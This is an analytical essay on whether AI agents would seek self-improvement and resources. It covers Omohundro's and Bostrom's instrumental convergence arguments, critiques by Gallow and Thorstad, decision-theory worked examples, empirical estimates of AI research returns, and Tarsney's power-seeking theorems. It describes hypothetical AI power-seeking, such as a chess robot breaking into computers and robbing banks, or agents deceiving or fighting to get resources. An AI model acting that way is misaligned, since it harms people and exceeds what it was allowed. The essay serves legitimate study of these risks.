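# Would AI agents choose to improve themselves and acquire capabilities?

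## The claim that AI agents will seek greater capability

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. It might plan deliveries, write and run programs, or play chess. Much of the literature on the risks of advanced AI holds that a sufficiently capable agent, whatever its goal, would also seek better skills, better tools and more resources, because these help with almost any goal. The literature treats this as important because each improvement might make further improvement easier. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib describes the usual account, in which each round of self-improvement yields an AI better able to carry out the next, until nobody can control the result. He then disputes that account.

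Training takes time, tools cost money, and either may turn out to be useless. Whether a person or an AI agent should seek them is a question for decision theory, which studies how agents ought to choose given their aims and beliefs.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a stamp collector wants money to buy stamps. A convergent instrumental goal is one that agents with many different final goals would all have reason to pursue. An agent makes a capability investment when it spends effort, time or resources, or takes a risk, to get training, tools or resources that may make its later actions more effective.

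### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The first drive he lists is self-improvement. A system that can foresee the results of its actions will find that it can alter its own software or hardware. Many alterations would be harmful by the system's own standards, but a good one benefits the system for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore concludes that systems will be "highly motivated" to discover and make such changes.

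Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot whose only aim is to win games against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it sets out to get both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also wants a more efficient search algorithm, and eventually to redesign itself completely. Omohundro treats these as separate drives: resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. His argument for efficiency is the most openly economic. Finding and installing an improvement takes resources only once, but the benefits last as long as the system does, so the system should make improvements early.

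In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) recast the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis". He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Three of the five things he listed concern capability: cognitive enhancement (better reasoning and knowledge), technological perfection (more efficient ways of turning inputs into things the agent values), and resource acquisition (matter, energy, space and computing power). The other two are survival and keeping one's final goals unaltered. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, and he gave the example that people have no drive to fill out tax returns even though doing so serves most people's goals.

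Bostrom cautioned that all three may take more effort or resources than they are worth. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. He cited the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. New technology takes effort and resources to obtain, learn and integrate with whatever the agent already uses. Agents that can't gather resources efficiently may often find that gathering them isn't worthwhile. He expected this last obstacle to shrink for a superintelligence, which could build one self-reproducing space probe and, with that single launch, gradually harvest a large part of the universe.

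Shorter statements of the claim tend to lose the caveats. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covers self-improvement in one sentence, which says that an agent that improves itself becomes better at achieving its end goal. It covers resource acquisition in another, which allows exceptions for strategic situations but doesn't mention what the agent might have to give up to get the resources. The claim is still made in this short form. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will", because being smarter probably helps with whatever one wants.

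### Solving a two-step choice

Testing that inference requires a way to compare an action that brings a benefit now with one that may bring a benefit later. The standard measure is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An action that yields 10 units of utility with probability 0.3, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 3. On the standard theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

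Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an AI would choose this way because inconsistent preferences leave it open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles. Other agents can profit from such inconsistencies, so a self-improving system has reason to remove them. Bostrom is less sure that all agents face this pressure. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent.

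A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Backward induction solves the tree by starting at the last choice and working back to the first, treating later choices as settled.

In a version of Omohundro's robot with invented numbers, the robot has time for 100 games this season, values each win at 1, and wins half its games. It can start playing at once or first use the time of 12 games to rewrite its search algorithm. The rewrite has an even chance of working. If it works, the robot wins three quarters of the remaining games with the new program, and if it fails, a quarter. The robot can tell whether the rewrite worked before it plays on, and it has kept a copy of the old program. It therefore has two choices, whether to rewrite and then which program to use, with a chance event between them.

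| First choice | Result of the rewrite | Second choice | Games left | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play at once | – | – | 100 | 50 |
| Rewrite | Works | New program | 88 | 66 |
| Rewrite | Works | Old program | 88 | 44 |
| Rewrite | Fails | New program | 88 | 22 |
| Rewrite | Fails | Old program | 88 | 44 |

We can find the robot's best choice by working backward from its later decisions. If the rewrite has worked, the robot uses the new program and expects 66 wins. If it has failed, the robot goes back to the old one and expects 44. The two outcomes are equally likely, so rewriting gives 55 expected wins. Playing at once gives only 50, so the robot should rewrite.

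The robot should try the rewrite only because it can restore its old program from the copy if the rewrite goes wrong. Without the copy, the two branches would be 66 and 22, and their average would be 44, which is less than 50.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

If the season lasts only 40 games and nothing else changes, the robot wins 20 by playing at once. Rewriting its program first leaves 28 games, of which it wins 21 if the rewrite works and 14 if it doesn't, for an average of 17.5, so it should play at once. The better program would still help, since the robot would win 30 games instead of 20 if it were given a working copy without missing any games. Anyone who predicted that the robot would seek the better program just because it would help would be wrong.

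In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that a capability would be valuable to an agent to the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might fail. Similarly, if a superintelligence's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop to enhance its mind or hoard resources, since the milk would arrive later. Gallow suspects that the word "incentivised" makes this step easy to miss. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain a capability may mean either that having it would be valuable or that pursuing it would be rational, so an argument can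 easily establish the first and then rely on the second.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He finds that several recent authors state instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume, or argue, that Goal Pursuit follows. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental goals, likewise describes writers as taking the usefulness of certain goals to support a thesis about rational agents.

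Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Gallow is deterred by what it would take to get a fortune, whereas Thorstad declines even though he could get the money easily. An expected utility calculation counts both obstacles against getting the money, but they depend on different facts about an agent. Scruples require an agent that values more than one thing. Omohundro's robot values only chess, so only the chess it would have to give up could deter it.

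Gallow reports one reply that people have made to him in conversation: a superintelligence could get resources and enhancements at so little cost that acquiring them would be rational whenever it was useful. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, and Bostrom himself holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Gallow's answer seems to overlook that the hours needed to build a tool depend on the builder's skill, whatever the builder wants. But a more skilled agent could also achieve more in those hours by working directly on its goal, so it gives up more when it stops to improve itself. Greater intelligence therefore reduces the hours needed but raises the value of each hour, and no general argument shows which effect is larger.

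These objections are compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which covers only what is "likely" for "many" agents, and his caveats show that he knew enhancement has drawbacks. He thinks enhancement would be very valuable to an agent with nearly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. The chess robot with a 40-game season is at the opposite extreme. The thesis alone does not establish how much of the range between them favours self-improvement.

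### Changing oneself, acquiring tools, acquiring resources

"Greater capability" covers three kinds of gains, which differ considerably in what they require and how they can go wrong. An agent may change itself, through further training or by modifying its own program. It may acquire a tool without changing itself. Or it may acquire resources, such as money, energy or computing power. These categories differ slightly from Bostrom's, since he classes faster algorithms for running a software agent's own mind as technology, and here they count as self-change.

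Unlike acquiring a new calculator, self-modification could change an agent's goals. Omohundro warned in his 2008 talk that a modification that subtly altered a system's goals might make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. If Anyone Builds It's *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* similarly argues that small differences in how AIs decide to change themselves can lead to dramatic differences in what they end up pursuing. Because of this risk, Omohundro expects systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, which adds to the effort of self-modification. A bad change may also be hard to undo. The robot's 55 expected wins depended on its noticing a botched rewrite and restoring the old program. If the rewrite also damages its ability to notice the problem, it can't choose to go back, and its expected wins drop to 44.

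Acquiring a tool doesn't change an agent's goals, and the agent can usually stop using a bad one. The drawbacks are those Bostrom lists, namely the resources needed to get the tool, learn to use it and integrate it. He adds that even an agent with no rivals might decline to develop a technology that could threaten its own stability. The difference between acquiring a tool and self-modification is less clear when the tool is another AI agent. Omohundro imagines a system that cannot modify itself building "proxy agents" to do the modified computations. A proxy capable enough to be worth building may have goals that its maker has to worry about.

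Resources are the most flexible thing an agent can acquire, because it can gather them in small amounts and put them to uses it has not yet thought of. However, their value depends on what the agent can do with the available technology, and somebody else may already own them, in which case the agent must trade, deceive or fight to get them. Bostrom shows how far acquisition could go with the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them and then use ever more resources to keep checking that there really were 32. This assumes that using the resources has no relevant downside for the agent and that no alternative action has a higher expected utility.

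### What the decision turns on

That condition can fail in several ways in the 100-game season. If the rewrite took the time of 30 games instead of 12, the robot would expect about 44 wins, fewer than the 50 it would expect from playing without rewriting. If the rewrite still took 12 games but had a one-in-five chance of success instead of one in two, the robot would expect 48.4 wins. It would also expect 48.4 if the chance stayed at one in two but a successful rewrite let it win only 60% of games.

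Raising the value of the goal strengthens the case for self-improvement only when the agent must give up or risk something other than progress toward that goal. Doubling the value of every win doesn't change the robot's decision, because the robot gives up games to rewrite itself, so the loss and the gain both double. But if an agent must spend money it wants for another purpose, or risk something else it cares about, a more valuable goal justifies spending or risking more for the same improvement in its odds.

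Finally, whether the robot should rewrite its algorithm depends on its alternatives. So far the only alternative was to start playing at once, and rewriting was better by five expected wins. Suppose the robot can also borrow a program that wins 60% of its games and takes no playing time to obtain. Borrowing yields 60 expected wins, while rewriting yields 59.4, even with the borrowed program as a fallback. The robot should now leave its own algorithm alone, even though the rewrite would take the same time, be as likely to succeed and improve the algorithm as much as before.

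## When a costly investment in capability pays

The chess robot gave up games for its rewrite, and games were also what it wanted. Agents often give up something else, such as money, effort or computing time, which has to be put on a common scale with the goal before the two can be compared. Suppose an agent has a single task, with success worth 100 units of utility. If it acts now, its chance of success is 40%. It can also train first, which reduces its utility by 10 units and works half the time. If training works, the chance of success rises to 80%. Otherwise it stays at 40%. Call this the training example.

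### The break-even cost

The last choice in the tree is whether to attempt the task. An attempt is worth 80 if the training worked and 40 if it failed. Giving up is worth 0, so the agent attempts the task either way.

| First choice | Result of training | Chance of success | Value of the attempt | Value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | – | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Train | Works | 80% | 80 | 70 |
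| Train | Fails | 40% | 40 | 30 |

The two results of training are equally likely, so training is worth the average of 70 and 30, which is 50. Acting now is worth 40, so the agent should train. Half the time it will end up with 10 units less than if it had acted now, but it can't know in advance which result it will get.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. The agent will attempt the task whatever it chooses first, and it will do so with at least its present skill. Training therefore adds something only when it works, and what it then adds is the rise in the chance of success multiplied by the value of the goal. In the example that comes to 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Training pays if

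cost < (chance that it works) × (rise in the chance of success) × (value of the goal).

The right-hand side is the break-even cost. At a cost of 20 the agent would be indifferent, and at 25 it should act now.

If we hold the cost at 10 and lower one other quantity at a time, training stops being worthwhile when its chance of working drops below 25%, when the skill it produces gives less than a 60% chance of success, or when the goal is worth less than 50. An agent's existing skill can also be a reason not to train. An agent that already succeeds 70% of the time gains only 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 from training that may raise its success rate to 80%, which is less than the cost of 10.

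If training costs nothing, any chance of even a small improvement makes it worthwhile. Gallow points out that some definitions of "power" equate it with the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs. Power in that sense is always worth having, but so is anything else that might be useful and costs nothing.

The rule also depends on failed training doing no harm. The chess robot ensured this by keeping a copy of its old program. If a failure permanently cut the agent's chance of success from 40% to 20%, training would be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 40, the same as acting now.

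### Trying again, and knowing when to stop

An agent whose training has failed may be able to train again. It can't recover the 10 units it has spent, so it faces the same choice as before, where training is worth 50 and acting is worth 40. The option to retry raises the value of the first attempt to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 55. Allowing a third attempt raises that value to 57.5. With no limit on attempts, the agent keeps training until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average and costs 20. The task is then worth 80 to the agent, so the plan is worth 60.

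Being able to retry makes a worthwhile investment more valuable, but the break-even cost is still 20. If one attempt costs more than its expected return, so does the next, and the option to retry has no value. This assumes that every attempt has the same 50% chance of success. If a failure is evidence that the training doesn't suit the agent, a second attempt is worth less than the first.

An agent that can retry a task without penalty should often find out whether it needs training before it trains. Suppose it has three free tries and needs to succeed only once. With its present skill, it fails all three tries with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, so it succeeds at least once 78.4% of the time. Training first is worth 78.8 after its cost, which is hardly better. The agent does better if it tries twice with the skill it has and trains only if both tries fail. Two tries succeed 64% of the time,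 and in the remaining 36% the agent is back in the original training example, worth 50, so this plan is worth 64 + 0.36 × 50 = 82.

After successful training, an agent has to decide whether to continue. Suppose its chance of success is now 80%, and a second round of training would raise it to 90% on the same terms as the first, 10 units for a 50% chance of working. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 units, which is less than the 10 it would spend. The agent should stop because it has less left to gain than before, even though it could still improve.

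### More tasks, and longer waits

Training that costs 25 isn't worthwhile for one task worth 100, because the expected gain is only 20. If the agent can use the same training for two such tasks, the expected gain is 40 and the training is worthwhile. This is a numerical example of Omohundro's argument for early improvement. The second round of training, which costs 10 and isn't worthwhile for one task, breaks even with two and is worthwhile with three.

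Whether an agent would improve itself therefore depends largely on how many tasks it has. A system that someone starts up to answer one question and then shuts down has much less reason to improve itself than one that expects to pursue the same goal for decades, even if the two have identical abilities and care about the same thing. The tasks also need to be separate sources of value. If doing the second adds nothing once the first has succeeded, the second is only a backup in case the first fails.

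Delay, however, makes training less worthwhile. Suppose training uses up nothing but time, and each step of waiting multiplies the value of everything that follows by 0.9. The agent might prefer results sooner, or there might be a 10% chance at each step that the opportunity disappears, for example because somebody else takes it. An attempt after training is worth 60 on average. If training takes three steps, that is worth 43.7 now, which is more than the 40 from acting at once, so the agent should train. If training takes four steps, it is worth only 39.4 now, so the agent should act at once. A more patient agent, whose factor is 0.99, would wait up to 40 steps for the same training.

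As with the chess robot, raising the value of the goal makes no difference here, because what the agent gives up is part of the goal. Gallow's quart of milk is the extreme case, where hardly any delay is worth accepting.

Discounting also limits how much an agent should pay for training, even when its supply of tasks is endless. If the agent faces one task worth 100 at every step forever, and its discount factor is 0.9, the whole series is worth as much as ten tasks now. It should therefore pay at most 200 for the training, ten times the original break-even cost. If the training costs less than that, Omohundro's advice to do it early holds as long as the agent has nothing useful to learn by waiting, because each step of delay loses part of the benefit.

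### Option value

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how much its goal matters. The goal is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, so its expected value is 60. Acting now is worth 24. Training now is worth 26, because the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12 and the cost is 10. Training therefore passes the break-even test by 2 units.

If the agent can learn the goal's value before deciding whether to train, it can do better. If the goal is worth 100, the agent trains and gains 10. If the goal is worth 20, training would add only 4 and use up 10, so the agent acts without training and gains nothing. Postponing the choice therefore raises the average gain from 2 to 5, and the difference of 3 is option value. The agent should be willing to give up as many as 3 units to learn the goal's value beforehand.

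*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works this out for irreversible investments. It considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Because development is permanent, the prospect of learning more gives preservation an extra value, which a decision-maker who compares only today's estimates will miss. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, and the agent in the example above gains by waiting even though it isn't risk-averse.

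The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives three conditions for this extra value in its account of cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility, and an opportunity to learn. The training example shows why all three are needed. If the agent already knew the goal's value, or could never learn it in time, it would gain nothing by waiting. Now suppose the agent can instead buy a tool for 10 units that has the same chance of working as the training, and can return it unused for a full refund. This investment is reversible, so the agent can buy the tool at once, learn the value of its goal, and return the tool if the goal is worth only 20. Buying now gains 5, the same as waiting, so the agent has no reason to wait.

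The economist Robert Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as "killing" an option, because the firm gives up the chance to use later information in deciding whether and when to spend. The value of that chance is part of the cost of investing, and it can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modelled a project whose benefits and costs both change unpredictably over time. Their simulations found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The original training example, with an expected benefit of 20 and a cost of 10, would only just qualify. An agent with a fixed task and known odds needn't demand such a margin, because the figure applies when benefits and costs keep changing. Even so, an agent that invests whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost will often invest too soon. Dixit and Pindyck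 (1994) based a general account of firms' investment decisions on irreversibility and continuing uncertainty, where waiting brings better but never complete information.

Waiting to learn delays the payoff, and the literature has two measures of option value that account for this delay differently. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how the environmental concept relates to the one in Dixit and Pindyck. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. The Arrow and Fisher measure is the value of learning to someone who has postponed, while the Dixit and Pindyck measure is the net value of postponing. If finding out the goal's value in the example takes one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of the plan to learn first falls from 29 to 26.1. Postponing without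 learning would be worth 23.4, so learning is worth 2.7 to an agent that waits. But training now is worth 26, so waiting gains only 0.1. With a second step of delay, training now would be the better choice.

Some things an agent might acquire are harder to reverse than others. The OECD's example of a permanent commitment is equipment that can't be converted to another use, such as a fishing fleet. Practising a narrow skill is similar, because the agent can't recover the effort if the skill turns out to be useless. But an agent that doesn't know what it will need can hold money and spend it when it finds out. Uncertainty about future needs is therefore a reason to delay specialised training, but it can also be a reason to gather resources early, if they are easy to get and keep.

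### Risk aversion and goals that can be satisfied

So far the amounts have been in units of utility, which already reflect how much the agent cares about each outcome. But an agent may value its second hundred units of a resource, such as money or energy, less than its first, and this makes it cautious about gambling with that resource.

Suppose an agent with 100 units of a resource can stake 36 on an improvement that is equally likely to leave it with 144 units or 64, an average of 104. If the agent's utility is linear, meaning every unit is worth the same to it, the investment is attractive. If its utility is instead the square root of what it holds, keeping the 100 units gives it a utility of 10. Investing gives it 12 or 8, which average 10, so it is indifferent. Even a tiny extra fee would then make it refuse, although investing would still raise its expected resources.

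Risk aversion can encourage an agent to invest in capabilities that protect what it already has. Suppose an agent faces an even chance of keeping its 100 units or dropping to 36, and can buy a tool that removes the danger. A risk-neutral agent, with linear utility, should pay up to 32 for the tool, its average loss. A risk-averse agent with square-root utility should pay up to 36, because it values the gamble the same as 64 units for certain. If the tool costs 34, only the risk-averse agent buys it. A prediction that risk-averse agents won't improve themselves therefore holds only for speculative improvements, not protective ones.

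Satiable goals, which some finite amount satisfies completely, give clearer results. An agent that wants 100 units and has no use for more gains nothing by reaching 144 and loses by falling to 64, so it should reject the 36-unit stake. An agent that needs 144 units and gets no value from anything less should accept, since it otherwise has no chance of reaching its goal. The agents choose differently because only the first already has enough to satisfy its goal.

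Even an agent with a modest goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, usually has some remaining doubt about success that more resources could reduce. If success is worth 100 units, the agent is 99% sure of it, and training has an even chance of making it 99.9% sure, then by the break-even rule the training is worth 0.5 × 0.009 × 100 = 0.45 units. A checking device that uses no resources is still worth using, but almost any real use of resources is enough to stop the agent. With an unbounded goal, the gains don't have to shrink like this.

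### Do the returns to self-improvement fall?

These calculations took the effect of training as given. Whether a system can keep finding improvements with reasonable effort is an empirical question, and people debated it long before they had much data. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system applies proportionally more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty roughly cancel, and the system improves by about the same amount in each period. Benthall thought such a rise plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first.

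He then looked for recalcitrance in prediction, which he took to be part of any intelligence worth having. An agent that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, might improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data. And it can get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concluded that an agent could not set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own program, though he granted that his argument was not decisive.

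A limit affects an agent's decision only when the agent is close to it, and Benthall did not estimate how close agents are. Language model training turned out to be far from its limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Benthall's argument is also narrower than his conclusion suggests. He held that to predict better, a system would above all need faster hardware and better data, which is a reason to expect agents to modify themselves less and acquire more resources.

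By 2026 researchers could measure how far AI agents improve the algorithms used to train AI models. Companies and researchers, not the agents, decided that this work should be done, so the evidence concerns what the work yields. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the upper branches. Once the robot has picked the low fruit, it has little to do, while a slower human can still reach the rest. Someone paying for both gets the most apples by using the robot until another dollar spent on it yields no more than a dollar spent on the human. If the robot can reach half the apples and finds them four times as fast per dollar as the human, that point comes when it has picked two thirds of the low fruit, or a third of all the apples on the tree.

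Unlimited attempts were worth 60 in the training example because the agent could repeat its training with the same odds each time. But in the model, a robot that has already searched the low branches has worse odds the second time. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's work on a well-studied algorithm at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another, but they are clear that running the agent twice doesn't double the value.

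Their examples also show that an investment can be worthwhile even when the chance of success is low. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training of a small language model. Over about two days it tried around 700 changes and found some 20 that helped, or about one in 35. Together they gave an improvement of roughly 11%. The search was worthwhile because each trial took about five minutes on one chip and the agent could discard changes that failed. Most of the successful changes were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to speed up the same kind of training, people made the larger advances, including a new optimisation method that cut training time by 21%, while two patches from AI systems saved about 1% each.

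METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, used that contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare returns in dollars. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran AI agents from an existing record and looked for the budget at which a human would have achieved as much as the agent. This "expenditure horizon" was between $0 and $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only changes that looked good by chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress and then levelled off.

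METR considers its estimate of the human cost very rough. Its set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR found that cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the agents' highest speed-up. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the test left out the newest models, which The Decoder listed as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the apple-picking model, a stronger agent reaches higher branches and starts again on untouched fruit, so a plateau for one generation doesn't predict a plateau for the next.

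### Feedback from one improvement to the next

An improvement in AI can also help produce later improvements. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. They multiply three responses: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1, because each gain leads to a proportionally larger one, and the effect fades if the product is below 1.

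They put the first response at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the outcome depends on whether the second exceeds roughly 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

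But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, had come in the last four points, the return would have been about 19% per point over that stretch, well above the threshold. That split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues do believe the return has been increasing. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is best read as weak evidence that the feedback was below the threshold on average, and very little evidence about where it stood by late 2026.

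Even strong feedback may eventually stop amplifying gains. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the feedback from each improvement by the rate at which further research gets harder. Gains amplify while this ratio is above 1. In his main example, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach, and the rate is 2 divided by the distance still to go. If the feedback stayed at 5, the ratio would start at 2.5 and fall to 1 when capability reached 0.6. After that, each improvement would do less to produce the next. A scientific advance could move the limit and restart the process. More money or computing power would speed up progress without changing the ratio, at least in the simplest version of the model. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that gains are amplifying.

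An agent can have good reason to improve itself even when the feedback is far below Burtsev's threshold. In the training example, the first round gains 10 units and the second would lose 5, so the agent trains once and stops. Strong feedback makes the first round more valuable, because a successful round makes cheaper or better rounds possible afterwards, but with a single task this increase is limited. Once the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at the task, later improvement can at most make success certain, which is worth 20 more units. The first round has an even chance of getting the agent to 80%, so the prospect of later improvement adds at most 10 units to the round's break-even cost. The first round is therefore never worth more than 30 units, however quickly the agent could improve afterwards. With a hundred such tasks, the limit would be 3,000.

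## What the theorems about power and resources prove

Bostrom's thesis covers many more cases than the training example, which has one goal and one possible improvement. Nobody could check every combination of goal and situation, so several researchers have tried to prove general results that hold whatever the agent wants. Most of these results concern power, which here means the ability to influence what happens. Skills, tools and resources are all sources of power.

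### Positions as sets of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent's choices as a finite decision tree whose branches end in outcomes from a fixed list of at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery, and he describes an agent's position in the tree by all the lotteries it could still get from there. For example, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time when it tries, and can also fail on purpose, can get any chance of success from 0 to 40%. Successful training raises the maximum to 80%.

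Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility and are certain that their utilities won't change. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. To represent complete ignorance of an agent's final goals, he assigns these utilities at random, under three conditions. Any assignment must be as likely as the same numbers shuffled among the outcomes. Every range of possible assignments must have some chance of occurring. And there must be no chance that all outcomes have the same utility, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no goals. Tarsney calls such an agent a random agent, and it chooses at random between equally good options.

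Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which is more powerful according to some ranking. Power under that ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and even a 51% chance is enough. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each definition requires its condition to hold for every way of setting the utilities that meets the three conditions.

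### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney defines four rankings and proves a proposition about each.

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and at least one more | Strictly convergent (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker position offers, with room to move away from it in any direction | Absolutely convergent (Proposition 2) |
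| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some outcomes swap names | Weakly convergent (Proposition 3) |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some outcomes swap names | Strictly convergent (Proposition 4) |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one position lets the agent pick outcome A or B, and a second lets it pick A, B or C. An agent whose favourite is C chooses the second position. Any other agent can get its favourite from either position, so it chooses between them at random. If no two outcomes tie, C is the favourite a third of the time, and the agent chooses the second position with probability 2/3.

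Interiority gives every agent a reason to prefer a stronger position. Suppose a weak position gives outcomes A, B and C a one-third chance each, while a strong position lets the agent raise any one of them to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. The agent can then make its favourite outcome more likely, whichever it is. Tarsney's proof generalises this by starting from the agent's best lottery in the weak position and shifting a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. The strong position offers this new lottery too, because the old one lies strictly inside the set of lotteries available there.

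Inclusion and interiority rank very few pairs of real options, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. The permuted versions rank more pairs by ignoring which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. Under permuted inclusion, a choice between B and C gives more power than A alone, because swapping the names of A and B would put A among the options in that choice. An agent with random preferences over the three outcomes will prefer the choice between B and C two times out of three.

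The extra lotteries don't always make agents more likely to choose a position. In a simplified version of Tarsney's counterexample, the first position gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. The second lets the agent choose between a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of A, and an 80% chance of B with a 20% chance of A. Swapping A and B turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position gives more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer A choose the first position and agents that prefer B choose the second, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. The 80% option doesn't change this because it benefits only agents that would have chosen the second position without it.

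Permuted interiority excludes such cases, but some agents still choose less power. Suppose a weak position gives outcome A an 80% chance and outcomes B and C 10% each. A strong position gives B at least a 70% chance and lets the agent divide the other 30% among the three outcomes. An agent that cares only about B takes the strong position, since it can make B certain. An agent that cares only about C also takes it, since it can raise C's chance from 10% to 30%. But an agent that cares only about A stays in the weak position, since the strong one would reduce A's chance from 80% to at most 30%.

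Tarsney suggests that several familiar instrumental goals are instances of these kinds of power. Money, energy or computing resources would add power by interiority if they raised the agent's chances of success in whatever it tried. He admits that this idealises quite a bit. He treats cognitive improvement as a way to extract more information from evidence the agent already has. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. This argument is closely related to I. J. Good's theorem on the value of free information.

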